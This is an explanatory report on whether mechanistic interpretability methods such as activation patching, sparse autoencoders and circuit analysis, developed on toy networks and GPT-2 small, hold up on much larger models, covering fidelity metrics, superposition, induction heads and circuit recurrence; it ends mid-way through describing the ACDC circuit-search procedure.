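# Do interpretability methods validated on small models hold up on frontier models?

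## What do interpretability methods do, and what would it mean for one to hold up?

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Reading a network's program code helps little, because its behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers instead study its activations, the internal values it computes while processing an input. Mechanistic interpretability is the strand that looks for the mechanisms behind a network's abilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard: people understand how a network makes decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

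Researchers developed most of these methods on small networks and later applied them to models thousands of times larger. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, such as the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A method that works on a small network may fail on a frontier model, or succeed in one respect and fail in another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original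 token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

The first half of each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token's stream to another's. The second half is an MLP, or feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Its hidden units are the model's neurons, and each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input. The shortage of dimensions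 is one reason to suspect superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds many alternative MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token.

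### Observing, intervening and replacing

The simplest way to study activations is to record them and look for patterns. A researcher might save the residual stream for thousands of sentences, half of them true and half false, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A probe starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal. Observation alone cannot complete that test, because an activation may contain information that the rest of the model does not use.

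To find out what a part causes, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a part's output, either by setting it to zero or by fixing it at its average over many inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred the average, since later parts of the model may depend on the usual value and zeros gave them noisy results. Activation patching is more selective: it swaps in the value that the same part had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the question of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

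1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one MLP layer with the value saved from the Louvre prompt.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for each of the other layers.

If patching a layer moves the answer towards "Paris", that layer carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences with the same grammar, so the experiment does not locate the parts that process English or grammar. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the parts that represent the language.

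The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Replacing a part's activations in a run that gives the right answer with those from another run tests whether the part is necessary for that answer. Copying the part's activations from the successful run into the other one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, disabling one of them changes nothing, so it looks unimportant. Real models contain such backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

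Patching parts one at a time also takes a separate run for each part, which requires a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, using two forward runs and one backward run. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) checked such estimates on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and found them accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too low. The method that is practical on a large model is therefore sometimes an approximation of the one that people trust on a small model.

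Researchers can also replace an activation with an approximation built from simpler pieces. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction in the dictionary, each f measures how strongly that feature is present (most are zero), b is a constant, and ε is the error left over. If the model behaves the same when the later layers receive the sum without ε, the approximation has kept what those layers use.

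### Measuring fidelity

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, compares an approximation with the activations themselves:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̂ is the approximation of x, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over a test set. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average. The value can exceed 1 when the reconstruction is worse than that guess, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out.

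The four activations (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an average of (0, 0), and their squared distances from it add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20. An approximation that returns the first two exactly and gives (0, 0) for the others has a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, so its FVU is 2/20, or 10%. But along the second axis alone, its FVU is 2/2, or 100%, because it loses all the variation there.

Something similar happens in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, where a single direction accounts for 78% of the variance. The autoencoder's total FVU there is 4.7%, but it rises to 20.8% when that direction is excluded.

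FVU also counts every error alike, whether or not later layers depend on it. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. It uses the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the calculation as three runs over the same text, one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions in their place and one with zeros:

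Loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with reconstructions is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 9.8/10, or 98%. Yet an increase of 0.2 means the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. The percentage is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much. With a baseline whose loss was 3.0, the same reconstructions would score 80%.

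Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues object to the measure for this reason in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on it, but GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two measures can also rank results differently. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. FVU was roughly similar whether the autoencoder reconstructed the residual stream or the output of an attention or MLP layer, but the model's loss rose more when the reconstruction replaced the residual stream. They suggest this is because an error in the residual stream affects everything computed after it, while one layer contributes only a small part of the stream. Comparing a small model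 with a large one therefore requires the same measure, taken at the same kind of place in both.

Circuits need measures of their own. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, and faithfulness measures how well it does so alone. Researchers choose a score m, often the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They measure it for the whole model M, for the circuit C with everything outside it ablated, and for the model with all its parts ablated, written ∅:

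Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this form because its values are easy to interpret. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means it matches the whole model.

A faithful circuit may still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task, so that either one alone would be perfectly faithful. They therefore also test completeness, which requires the circuit C and the model M to score alike after the same parts K are removed from both. That is, |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside C, where m is the score. In the imagined model, if C is the first circuit and K is all of it, nothing is left of C, but the model can still do the task with the second circuit. Wang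 and colleagues' own circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to pick out the indirect object of a sentence, reached 87% of the model's score, but a search for the worst K found a gap nearly as large as the model's score.

These scores depend heavily on procedure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers ablate often change faithfulness significantly. A circuit can also score higher than the full model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 189 attention heads alone gave the right answer a margin of 0.89, against 0.55 for the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a general way this can happen. Some heads push against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them looks better than the full model.

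### The range of sizes

The smallest models in the range are toy networks, which researchers build for study. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They expected their ideas to remain "at least partially relevant" for much larger models.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is larger than these and became the field's standard test model. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 124 million parameters. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this specification. The next group is open models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. It includes Gemma 2, which has versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

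Production models are the ones that companies sell access to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their current models, and outsiders cannot normally record the activations, so the largest open models are important to outside researchers. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model when it appeared in July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It has about 22,600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only some of them for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimates that it uses 50 billion per token, about 400 times GPT-2 small's total.

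### Four meanings of "holds up"

The claim that a method holds up on larger models can mean any of four things:

- Feasibility: researchers can still run the method, given the computing power and the access to the model that they have.
- Recurrence: the method turns up the same findings, such as the same kinds of attention head doing the same job.
- Coverage: the share of the model's activations or behaviour that the method explains does not fall as models grow.
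- Usefulness: the result helps with a practical task more than a simpler method would.

A method that can be run on a larger model may not capture as much of it. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design but differed in size. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. An autoencoder with a dictionary of the same size will therefore still find features in a bigger model, but it will miss more of the model.

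High coverage does not guarantee understanding. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with an entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with just one feature but reveal no structure.

It is hard to judge whether a finding recurs in a larger model, because findings can vary even between models of the same size. A study by He and colleagues compared training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, and in another it took five, although the two models were 99% and 97% accurate. So a circuit found in a small model may be missing from a frontier model because of chance in training rather than size. For many tasks there is also no small-model finding to look for, because small models can't do them. Mueller and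 colleagues report that GPT-2 small completed 92% of indirect-object sentences correctly but answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, on which Gemma-2-2B scored 100%. They warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models. Even when a circuit does recur, it explains only one behaviour and doesn't show how much of the rest of the model the method can explain.

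How useful a method is depends on how well the alternatives do the same task. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the raw dimensions of the activations for locating the variables that a model computes with, and a method that learns from labelled examples did best. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still offer no advantage on a task like that. Conversely, a probe for a single property explains almost nothing about how a model works, but it may still be the best available detector of that property.

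## What was learned from toy networks and GPT-2-sized models?

Four studies published in 2022 and 2023 shaped many of researchers' later expectations about large models. They explained how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, how transformers repeat patterns from earlier in a text, how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers.

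### Superposition in a toy network

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses, which makes it hard to check whether the model stores them in superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. Their input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

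h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction representing one feature in h, and Wᵀ uses the same directions to reconstruct the features. The bias b adds a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

When a toy network had two dimensions for five features, the number of features it stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

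Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. The other corners are 144° away, with a cosine of −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the network computes:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wᵀh | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU, with no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
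| After ReLU, with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative interference without weakening feature 1. The bias removes the positive interference but weakens feature 1. Lengthening the directions by 20% and setting the bias to −0.45 would restore feature 1 to its full value, but a feature present at half strength would then come out at 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

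The scheme fails when several features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, Wᵀh is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in only 8% of inputs, so these errors are too rare to outweigh the benefit of storing all five. At 50% sparsity, two or more would occur together in 81% of inputs. ReLU is essential to the result. Without it, negative interference increases the loss as much as positive interference does, and storing more features than dimensions never improves the loss.

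The number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so large networks have room for many more than the toy network. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04. The toy network therefore makes superposition in language models plausible, but it can't show that language models use it. The pentagon network has 15 trainable parameters, according to *alternative models of superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks, and thought the neat geometry was probably at least partly specific to their model.

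### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied transformers trained on real text. Such models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. This improvement is one meaning of in-context learning, and they measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th.

An induction head is an attention head that completes a pattern which occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism has three steps:

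1. At the first "Dursley", a head in an early layer copies information about the preceding token into the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for positions that followed an earlier "Mrs". It therefore attends to "Dursley", meaning that it reads from that token's stream.
3. The induction head copies what it reads there and raises the logit of "Dursley".

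The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice. It also causes characteristic mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, while in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss). One-layer models showed neither change because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could carry out the mechanism, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

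The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning but only suggested that they account for most of it. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale series, which included the 13-billion-parameter model. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, compared with 200 for the small models, so the evidence for the full-scale series was mainly correlational. Other kinds of heads that combine information across layers might have formed at the same time, and large models have room for more of them. The researchers did find heads in the largest model that copied random sequences and also matched words between English, French and German. These findings make a broader role for the heads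 plausible but don't establish how large it is.

Later experiments on models of modest size strengthened the case that induction heads contribute causally to in-context learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. According to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), hindering the formation of induction heads during training worsened in-context learning, and encouraging it had the opposite effect. MLPs also contribute. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which covers eight small open models, ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head did at least as much damage as ablating the head itself.

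Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning also depends on how in-context learning is defined. The term can also refer to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads in the open model GPT-J that carry information about the task, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these function-vector heads were not induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that the two types of head are distinct but correlated. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did in all three models tested. For predicting tokens late in a text, induction heads eventually became more important in two of the three. The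 original claim about induction heads therefore fits the original measure of in-context learning better than it fits few-shot learning.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, which together do roughly this:

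| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
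| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when researchers disable the name movers |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything that comes later, so it mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Path patching changes only what one chosen destination receives:

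1. Take an original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, which has no right answer.
2. Run the model on the original. For one head, replace its direct contribution to the final logits with its contribution in the three-name version. Other heads continue to receive the original.
3. Measure how much the logit difference falls, average over many sentences and repeat for every head.
4. Make the heads with a large effect the new destination, and search for the heads that influence them.

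The first round found three name movers. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The next round found four S-inhibition heads, which mainly pass on the position of the first "John". A further round found the heads that detect the repetition. Unexpectedly, the induction heads among them supply a position here instead of predicting the next token.

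When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads compensated for much of the loss. Only four of these closely resembled name movers beforehand, so a search of the intact model could easily have missed the rest. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, which scored 87%, so the faithfulness score did not reveal that these heads were missing.

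Knowing the circuit helped predict a failure. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", where Mary is the correct name, raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while another mention of John, the name already repeated, lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

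The circuit's size depends on what one counts. It uses 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position, because each head matters at few positions. Both figures leave out the MLPs, which the researchers kept intact throughout. When they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

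In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders remeasured the faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead, which matches the description better, gave a median score well over 100%. Scores fell when the researchers replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

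The scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit often doesn't match the model on a particular sentence even though it does on average. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

A tiny network with a known program shows why no single procedure for testing whether a connection matters is correct. The network's task is to report what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. It uses a direct connection from its input to an attention head only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so patching in values from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. Replacing the values with zeros erases the positions, which makes the connection look essential. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions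 is part of the task.

A higher faithfulness score does not always mean a better explanation, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma. The Pythia score meant that the circuit separated the right and wrong answers more than three times as strongly as the whole model did. The Gemma score suggested that the circuit needed many more features.

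### Modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a complete explanation of a trained transformer. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest, then reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

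The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that each number a corresponds to the angle wa on a circle. The computation then runs as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
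3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies to get the logit of c.

Several frequencies help because a single frequency hardly separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the runner-up, which scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Waves of different frequencies peak together only at the right answer.

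Nanda and colleagues tested this account directly. The formula in steps 3 and 4, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so most of what the formula left out was harmful noise. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, whereas removing all the others improved it. The account also explained the sudden improvement in training. The rotation mechanism formed gradually while performance on unseen pairs was still poor, and performance jumped when the network lost its memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely in grokking.

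The setting was unusually favourable. The network had one task with exact answers, and the researchers could test it on every possible input. Because modular addition is periodic, they could see the structure with a standard mathematical tool, the Fourier transform. Superposition was largely unnecessary, since five frequencies require only ten directions and the residual stream had 128 dimensions. Most neurons responded to a single frequency. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues thought larger models would require automated methods and measures not tied to one task.

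### Predictions for large models

Together these studies suggest five things about large models, each of which researchers can test:

- Features are directions. A researcher who finds the right direction should be able to read a property from the activations or change it by adding to them. The toy network had this built in, while the addition network learned it in a more complicated form, with two directions for each frequency. Anthropic researchers soon looked for such directions in a one-layer language model with sparse autoencoders.
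- Features overlap. A larger model should use its extra dimensions to store more features, as the toy networks did when they had many more features than dimensions. Its single neurons would then remain hard to interpret, though researchers dispute how far superposition explains what neurons do.
- Behaviours sit in small circuits. A few heads at a few positions should account for most of the performance on a narrow task. The evidence for this in GPT-2 small concerns attention heads and says little about MLPs.
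- Circuits recur across models. Induction heads appeared in every model with at least two layers that Olsson and colleagues trained normally. The indirect-object circuit is a weaker precedent, because a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium already found output heads that did not all attend to the names.
- Parts are redundant. Disabling one part should often do little damage even if the model normally relies on it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If so, models trained without dropout should have fewer of them.

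## Do the circuits found in small models recur in larger ones?

A larger model might solve a task by the same steps as a small one, and it might also carry out those steps with corresponding attention heads. Comparisons between models give much stronger evidence that the steps recur than that the heads do. Most of these comparisons stop at a few billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. The main study of a much larger model examined a task that small models can't do, which means it tested whether the methods still work, not whether a known circuit recurs.

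### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, answers multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from high-school biology to accounting. To answer, a model must know which option is right and then output its letter, A, B, C or D. The researchers investigated only how Chinchilla finds the letter, using six topics on which it did well.

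Of the three Chinchilla sizes tested, only the largest could pick the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The smaller model reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers instead, so it could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters.

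Lieberum and colleagues applied three techniques from earlier work on small models:

- Logit attribution: they converted what each head and MLP adds to the residual stream into logits separately, which gave every part's direct effect on the right letter at once.
- Attention patterns: they looked at which tokens each important head reads from.
- Activation patching: they patched parts between questions with different right answers.

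All three worked. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. Patching in all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy.

The most interesting of the 45 heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. Some other heads spread their attention evenly over the four letters, and some attended mostly to one fixed letter, which cannot identify the right answer on its own.

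The correct letter heads depend on earlier heads. Each option's letter comes before its text, and a transformer passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the residual stream at "B" contains nothing about what option B says. Earlier heads, which the researchers called content gatherers, carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it to select the letter. The researchers did not confirm every step of this account, and they did not cover how the model determines which answer is right.

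The researchers looked most closely at what information the correct letter heads use. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. Three dimensions of these heads' queries and keys were enough to preserve performance on the original questions. In one typical head, the keys for A, B, C and D clustered at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the correct letter's cluster.

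The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should still work when the labels change. They tested this by altering the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| New punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | Only a third to a half of the loss recovered |
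| 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of A, B, C and D | No useful test, because the intact model did badly too |

The heads therefore seem to use a partly general idea of list position, combined with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the mechanism as a short program but warned that its variable names were correct only "to a first approximation". They expected the missing details to matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. They were more successful at locating important parts of a large model than at explaining what those parts compute.

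Some of the measurements also conflicted. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct effects had much less influence when patched individually. Elsewhere in their patching results, they suspected backup behaviour like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Self-repair without dropout

Backup behaviour does occur in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly raised the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers again.

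When an attention layer was disabled, a later one often contributed more than before, partly making up for the loss. The researchers named this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the disabled layer stopped raising it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation for backup behaviour. Wang and colleagues had suspected that it might be for GPT-2 small. The prediction that parts of large models are redundant held up in this case, but McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so they did not identify individual backup heads.

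Ablation underestimates the importance of any component that has a backup. The backup usually compensates only partly, though, so McGrath and colleagues expected ablation-based searches to remain somewhat informative.

Layers can also counteract one another in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A component's direct effect on the logits may therefore overstate its net effect on the output. GPT-2, the field's standard test model, showed no such pattern.

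### The same task at different sizes

To find out whether a circuit recurs, researchers need a task that both small and large models can do. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used four such tasks, including the indirect-object task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They studied Pythia, a family of open models, each with 154 snapshots saved during training. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each snapshot for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance. They left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because of the amount of computing required.

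The researchers examined the algorithm most closely on the indirect-object task. Pythia-160M used the same three main steps as GPT-2 small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. The researchers measured how much a model relied on each step by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute at that point. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed fairly steady through training and were also high in the larger models. At a ratio of 50%, other heads account for half of the effect, so the agreement is only approximate.

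The heads that carried out the steps did change. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, while the model's performance remained stable. There were differences between models as well:

- The circuit in Pythia-160M did not use duplicate token heads, but those in larger versions did.
- Heads that suppress names already mentioned hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia.
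- Larger models tended to have circuits with more parts, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

Heads can also differ between models of the same size, as He and colleagues' training runs showed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points, including five copies of GPT-2 small. They matched each head in one copy with the head that had the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did.

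These results are evidence that an algorithm found in one model will recur in another, but not that the heads implementing it will be in the same positions. A researcher who knows the indirect-object circuit can expect a larger Pythia model to contain name mover heads, and can test whether each head copies names. But the heads' positions in the smaller model don't show where they are in the larger one, so the researcher has to search every new model, and perhaps search the same model again after further training.

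The evidence for shared algorithms is also narrow. Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models on tasks simple enough for small models to do. They thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. Their largest circuits came from a model with a thousandth of Kimi K3's parameters.

### Making the search cheaper

A circuit map made on a small model does not transfer to a larger one, so researchers have to map the larger model separately, which can take a lot of computation. Patching every neuron in turn, at every position of a 1,024-token prompt, would take 2.7 billion runs of Chinchilla 70B, according to AtP\* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024).

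ACDC, or Automatic Circuit Discovery, automates the search for connections between parts. Conmy and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the procedure, which works backwards from the output:

1. Take a connection that leads into the output, and replace what it carries with the value from a prompt that has a different answer.
2. Measure the change in a score, such as the logit difference.
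3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for the other connections into the output, then for the connections into each part that remains.

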